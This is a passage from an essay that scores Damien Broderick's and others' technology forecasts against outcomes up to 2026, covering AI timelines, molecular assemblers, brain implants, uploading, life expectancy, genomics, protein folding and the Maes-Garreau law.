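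### Would anyone pay for it?

The Australian philosopher and critic Russell Blackford suggested that the Spike could stall if AI proved possible but too expensive. When discussing legal bans in his paper, Vinge argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of each advance in automation were so compelling that if one group held back, another would go ahead. The same competition gives people a reason to pay for AI despite its cost.

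Blackford was right that AI would be expensive, but wrong, at least so far, that the expense would stop it. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had expected $90 billion by the end of that year. The revenue shows that customers want the product, though not that the companies are profitable.

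Broderick also repeated a claim that the only AI to appear would be the kind that writes software. Yudkowsky's plan helps explain why this seemed plausible. He called source code "the natural domain of AI", proposed to start with an intelligent debugger, and thought cheaper software would pay for an AI industry. Programming did become one of the main uses of AI, but "only" was wrong, because the models that write programs also hold conversations and work on mathematics.

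### Broderick's range beside the forecasts of 2026

Broderick's date for the Spike, between 2030 and 2050, still looks ordinary. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This milestone falls short of a Spike, so these forecasts would leave little time for one by 2050. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, the early end of Broderick's range is realistic.

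Some evidence favours the earlier dates. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast was that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's mathematics results, which were a major reason for Patel's change of mind. But a forecaster who underestimates next year's test scores could still be right about 2047, since the last few jobs may be much harder to automate than the first.

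Forecasters also change their minds a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks individual forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, researchers known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

The record of older predictions gives little reason to trust any of these dates very far. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that the most common choice was 15 to 25 years ahead. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) chose 16 to 25 years, as did a slightly larger share of the non-experts (13 of 33). Predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, people writing before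 and after 2000 placed AI about equally far ahead, although most of the predictions fall within twenty years of one another.

British Telecom made its forecast for 2016 exactly 20 years ahead, and it did not come true. Broderick's range began 30 years ahead, further than forecasters usually choose. That was more cautious, but it is also the main reason nobody can say yet that he was wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala suspected that dates based on computer power were unreliable because AI might need new insights, which nobody can schedule. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They took the problem's age as a hint that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved", and the proof came 14 years later, with an AI's help.

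## How did the dates for nanotechnology, brain implants and longer life turn out?

Talking machines and computers that write programs arrived later than predicted. Most of what *The Spike* and the 2000 essay forecast outside computing has not happened. The main exception is protein folding, where AI fulfilled one of Broderick's own hopes a month before the deadline.

| Forecaster | Date | What was supposed to happen | Score |
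|---|---|---|---|
| Zyvex | 2010 | Preliminary results in nanotechnology | Hit |
| Drexler | 2015 | Nanotechnology | Missed |
| Merkle | 2020 at the latest | Molecular assemblers | Missed |
| Broderick | perhaps by 2020 | People share thoughts directly with computers | Missed |
| Broderick | 2040 or 2050 | Uploading | Open |
| British Telecom | 2016 | Genetic links to all diseases mapped | Missed |
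| British Telecom | 2020 | Average Western lifespan of a century | Missed |
| Broderick | by 2020 | Computing solves protein folding | Hit |
| Broderick | 2025 or 2030, cautiously 2050 | Full understanding of human genes | Open |

### Molecular assemblers

In MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who later joined Zyvex, explained the assembler, a programmable, general-purpose manufacturing device that can also copy itself. This ability to copy itself would make it cheap. Potatoes contain very intricate molecular machinery but cost less than a dollar a pound because a potato can make more potatoes.

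The working part would be a robotic arm about 100 nanometres long, built from a few million atoms. It would hold a reactive molecule against a surface at exactly the right spot until a bond formed. Merkle described four such molecular tools for building in diamond. One pulls a hydrogen atom off the surface and leaves an open bond. Another sets down a pair of carbon atoms where two hydrogens used to be. A third inserts single carbon atoms, and the fourth puts hydrogen back.

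Drexler said in 1995 that nanotechnology would arrive within 20 years, and Merkle expected assemblers by 2020 at the latest, but nobody has built one. Merkle was more cautious in the 1997 article, where he wrote that the ability to make such products was probably "a few decades away".

Zyvex counts as a hit only because "preliminary results" is such an easy standard to meet. By 2009 its researchers and their partners were using the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image single atoms, to strip hydrogen from silicon in chosen patterns. But according to Foresight Institute's *Zyvex profiled by Forbes*, the magazine thought the products themselves were at least ten years away, "if they are even possible".

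Broderick allowed that the work might stall at micro-electromechanical systems (MEMS), machines thousands of times larger than an assembler. The industry is roughly there now. Atomic Machines' *The Matter Compiler* lists motion sensors, inkjets and thermal cameras as the successes of MEMS and adds, "Nothing general came of it." The company sells an alternative, so it has a reason to be harsh, but the list is fair.

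### Would chipmakers have to build assemblers?

Merkle based his date on the limits of lithography, the process chipmakers use to print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. He compared this to building a car by throwing tools at it from more than a mile away. He wrote that the industry would have to move beyond lithography "in a decade or so" if hardware was to keep improving at the same pace. He argued that circuits would eventually need every atom in the right place, and that only assemblers could put them there.

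The industry kept lithography and improved it. Engineers put a film of water between the lens and the wafer and exposed the same layer several times with shifted patterns. In 2019 they began mass-producing chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which has about a fourteenth of the wavelength used before. They also stood the transistors on edge to fit more on a chip. Intel's Pentium II had 7.5 million transistors in 1997, and each of the two chips in Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has about 104 billion. The number per chip therefore doubled roughly every two years, though part of the gain comes from larger chips.

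Merkle was right that the old kind of progress would run into trouble. Clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2005, and each new generation of factories costs far more than the last. But a pressing need for a new technology doesn't mean anyone can build it, and a company under pressure will take the cheapest next step. The superposition of S-curves worked as Vinge had said it would, with a successor arriving each time, but it was never the one Merkle had named.

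Molecular parts for chips are still a proposal. In *The Post-Moore Era*, Ryan (2025), who works for a company in the field, asks whether they can take the industry past the limits of lithography or are "just another lab-bound dream".

### Building with atoms in 2026

Merkle's tools have made real progress, partly through his own work. He co-authored two papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government and a banknote printer.

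Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe something very close to his 1997 tool for placing carbon pairs, although they build on silicon rather than diamond. They scatter tall molecules over a flat surface and lower a flat silicon chip towards them, inverting the usual microscope, which holds one sharp tip above a flat sample. Each molecule carries two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers first remove two hydrogens from the chip, then knock off the iodine, bring the exposed carbon up against the gap and pull away, leaving the carbon pair on the chip. They then repeat the process with a fresh molecule.

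In this way they drew an X out of 18 carbon atoms. They also stacked carbon on carbon, which matters more for an assembler because most earlier structures of this kind extended only along the surface.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, had doubted that anyone could do this reliably. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced his exchange with Drexler on the question. One of Smalley's objections, "sticky fingers", was that the tool's atoms would bond to the atom being moved, so the tool could not let go. Drexler replied that his designs had no fingers, only a reactive molecule at the tip.

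The experiments partly support each of them. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, and it delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it kept the carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface, much as Smalley feared. But they then replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon with a carbon atom, shortened the molecule's legs, and got a tool that removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Cowie and colleagues instead prepared the surface first, which raised delivery to 93 per cent. Stickiness is therefore a real problem, but chemists can design around it, at least in simple cases.

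Reliability is still very far from what an assembler needs. Merkle estimated that one would contain hundreds of millions or billions of atoms, with none out of place, so that fewer than one operation in a billion could fail. The four steps that Cowie and colleagues used to build an eight-atom pattern succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. The chance of getting all four right is

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70.

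If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 tries. Detecting and repairing mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues have begun doing this by removing stray silicon atoms. They have removed about ten atoms in sequence.

Temperature is another obstacle. In 1997 Merkle said that IBM's logo of 35 xenon atoms had required cooling to 4 degrees above absolute zero, which was not ideal for large-scale manufacturing. The carbon X was made at the same temperature, although the silicon-removing tool also works at 77 degrees above absolute zero.

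Automation may speed up progress. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials. But *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) still places assemblers several stages ahead: first demonstrations with large instruments, then MEMS assemblers, then smaller ones, and finally huge numbers of nanoscale machines working in parallel. Even Ventura's sympathetic anniversary article, *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026), calls the molecular factory a long-term goal.

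### Thoughts and computers

Broderick himself suggested that people would share their thoughts directly with computers "perhaps by 2020". In 2004 Matthew Nagle, the first paralysed volunteer to use a long-term implant of the BrainGate type, moved a cursor with it. By the end of 2023, research groups around the world had tested implants for controlling computers and other devices in only about 67 people. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had added 12 by September 2025.

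Brain implants have improved a lot. In 2017 the fastest user typed about eight words a minute by steering a cursor. In 2023 a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute by trying to speak while a computer decoded her brain activity, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. A year later, a man with motor neurone disease was conversing through a similar system that got 97.5 per cent of his words right.

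These systems decode attempted movements, including those of the mouth and tongue, which is some way from sharing thoughts. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and their colleagues came closest to Broderick's forecast when they decoded sentences that volunteers only imagined saying. The study had four volunteers, and accuracy reached 74 per cent at best. The forecast could generously be called late on that basis, but it counts as missed here because Broderick was writing about people in general and because almost no information yet passes from devices to the brain. The main exception is the cochlear implant, which has given some hearing to around a million people, but it was already in use when he wrote.

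Uploading, for which he guessed 2040 or 2050, remains open. It would require at least a map of a person's brain, which has some 86 billion neurons. Researchers started with the worm *C. elegans* and had mapped its 302 neurons by 1986. In October 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. In 2025 another published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains about half a billion connections.

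Between the worm and the fly, the largest complete neural map doubled in size about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a human map would arrive early in the 22nd century. A human map by 2050 would require doubling about every 16 months. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and AI already does much of the tracing, so faster progress is quite possible.

Even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not be a working mind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that members of the project to simulate the worm from the bottom up said they were not yet halfway there, thirty years after its full wiring diagram became available. He advised anyone relying on uploading to hold off on dying "for another couple of centuries".

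### A century of life by 2020

According to Broderick, a British Telecom team expected in 1996 that the average Western lifespan would reach a hundred by 2020. American life expectancy at birth was 76.1 years in 1996, so it would have had to rise by about a year every year. Even in the countries where people lived longest, it rose only about a quarter that fast in the twentieth century.

US life expectancy at birth was 77.0 years in 2020, according to the US National Center for Health Statistics. Covid explains part of the shortfall, but life expectancy was only 78.8 in 2019 and 79.0 in 2024. For Australia, the Australian Bureau of Statistics gives a life expectancy of 81.2 years for men and 85.3 for women in 2018–2020.

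These official figures are calculated as if death rates will stay the same, so they understate how long today's babies will live if medicine improves. Even if British Telecom meant those babies, its forecast was wrong. The UK's Office for National Statistics, allowing for future improvement, expects boys born in 2020 to live to 87 on average and girls to 90.

In 2009 Kaare Christensen and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* that most babies born since 2000 in long-lived countries would reach a hundred if the gains of the past two centuries continued. But S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), examined the eight countries with the longest lives, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains had slowed since 1990. They expect no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men to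 reach a hundred this century unless someone finds a way to slow ageing. In 2025 José Andrade and colleagues forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live to a hundred on average.

This is largely because most of the earlier gains came from saving the young, and saving a baby adds eighty years to one life. So few children now die in rich countries that further gains have to come from the old, who often die of another disease a few years after being cured of one.

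Drugs that slow ageing would get around this, and there are candidates. In a 2009 study, rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth, even though they were already old when they started taking it. The evidence in people is thin. In a trial called PEARL, just over a hundred healthy adults took low doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The results, reported in 2025, showed no significant effect on the main measure, abdominal fat, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. The trial could not have shown whether the drug lengthens life. A much larger trial of the diabetes drug metformin, planned for about 3,000 people, was still short of money a decade after its organisers proposed it.

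### Genes and proteins

British Telecom also expected that by 2016 researchers would have identified genetic links to all diseases and everyone would carry a personal genome record on a health card. Sequencing a genome now costs several hundred dollars, down from around $100 million in 2001, but interpreting one is harder. Researchers have found the genes behind thousands of rare disorders, yet sequencing still gives no diagnosis to about half of the patients whose doctors suspect such a disorder. Common illnesses such as schizophrenia involve hundreds of regions of the genome, each with a tiny effect, and much of the inherited risk remains unexplained. As for the health card, England announced a plan in 2025 to sequence every newborn within ten years.

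Broderick's cautious estimate for a full understanding of our genes was 2050, but he thought 2025 or 2030 more likely. 2025 has passed, and biologists still know little about what thousands of human proteins do, and less about the 98 per cent of the genome that does not code for proteins. DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, predicts how changes in this non-coding DNA affect gene activity. AI may therefore speed up the work, but 2030 still looks too early.

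He did much better on protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take years. Broderick hoped that computing would solve this problem in the first two decades of the 21st century. On 30 November 2020 the organisers of a biennial prediction contest announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold had matched laboratory results for most of the contest's proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

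The method again differed from the one people had expected. In 1999 IBM announced Blue Gene, a $100 million supercomputer meant to simulate folding from the physics. AlphaFold instead learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out, and from comparisons of related proteins across species. It predicts the final shape without showing how the chain gets there. It also does poorly on proteins that have no fixed shape or switch between several, and the first version could predict little about the effects of a single mutation. So AlphaFold solved the prediction problem, which was Broderick's main concern, but did not explain the physics of folding.

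### Broderick's own deadline

Broderick's 1999 book *The Last Mortal Generation* described laboratory work towards immortality, Koval recalls in *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist*. In 2001 Broderick said that life-extending technology would have to arrive by about 2025 to be of any use to him. It had not arrived by then. He died in his sleep on 19 April 2025 after a long illness, three days before his 81st birthday, according to Black Gate's *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025).

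People who hope to escape death have an obvious motive for expecting that it will soon be possible. For a 1993 talk, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab took everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every one of them.

In The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly turned the idea into a law and named it after both Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same thing. Under this law, favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall just within the forecaster's lifetime. The evidence for it is poor. Maes kept no data, and when Kelly collected predictions of the singularity, only half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming everyone lives to a hundred.

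The Maes-Garreau law probably does not hold for AI. If it did, a 30-year-old forecaster would place AI about fifty years away and a 70-year-old only ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea another way and found that only 6 of 37 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts adds that the law could still apply to uploading and the singularity, because those might save the forecaster's life, whereas human-level AI by itself would not.

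Drexler's and Merkle's dates fell well within their own lifetimes, but this proves little. Drexler was forty in 1995, and almost any twenty-year forecast made at that age would fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Broderick's dates fit the law badly. He was 56 when the American edition appeared, and would have been 86 at the start of his range for the Spike and 106 at the end. He would have been at least 95 by his date for uploading. He wanted the technology by 2025 but did not make his forecasts earlier to match.
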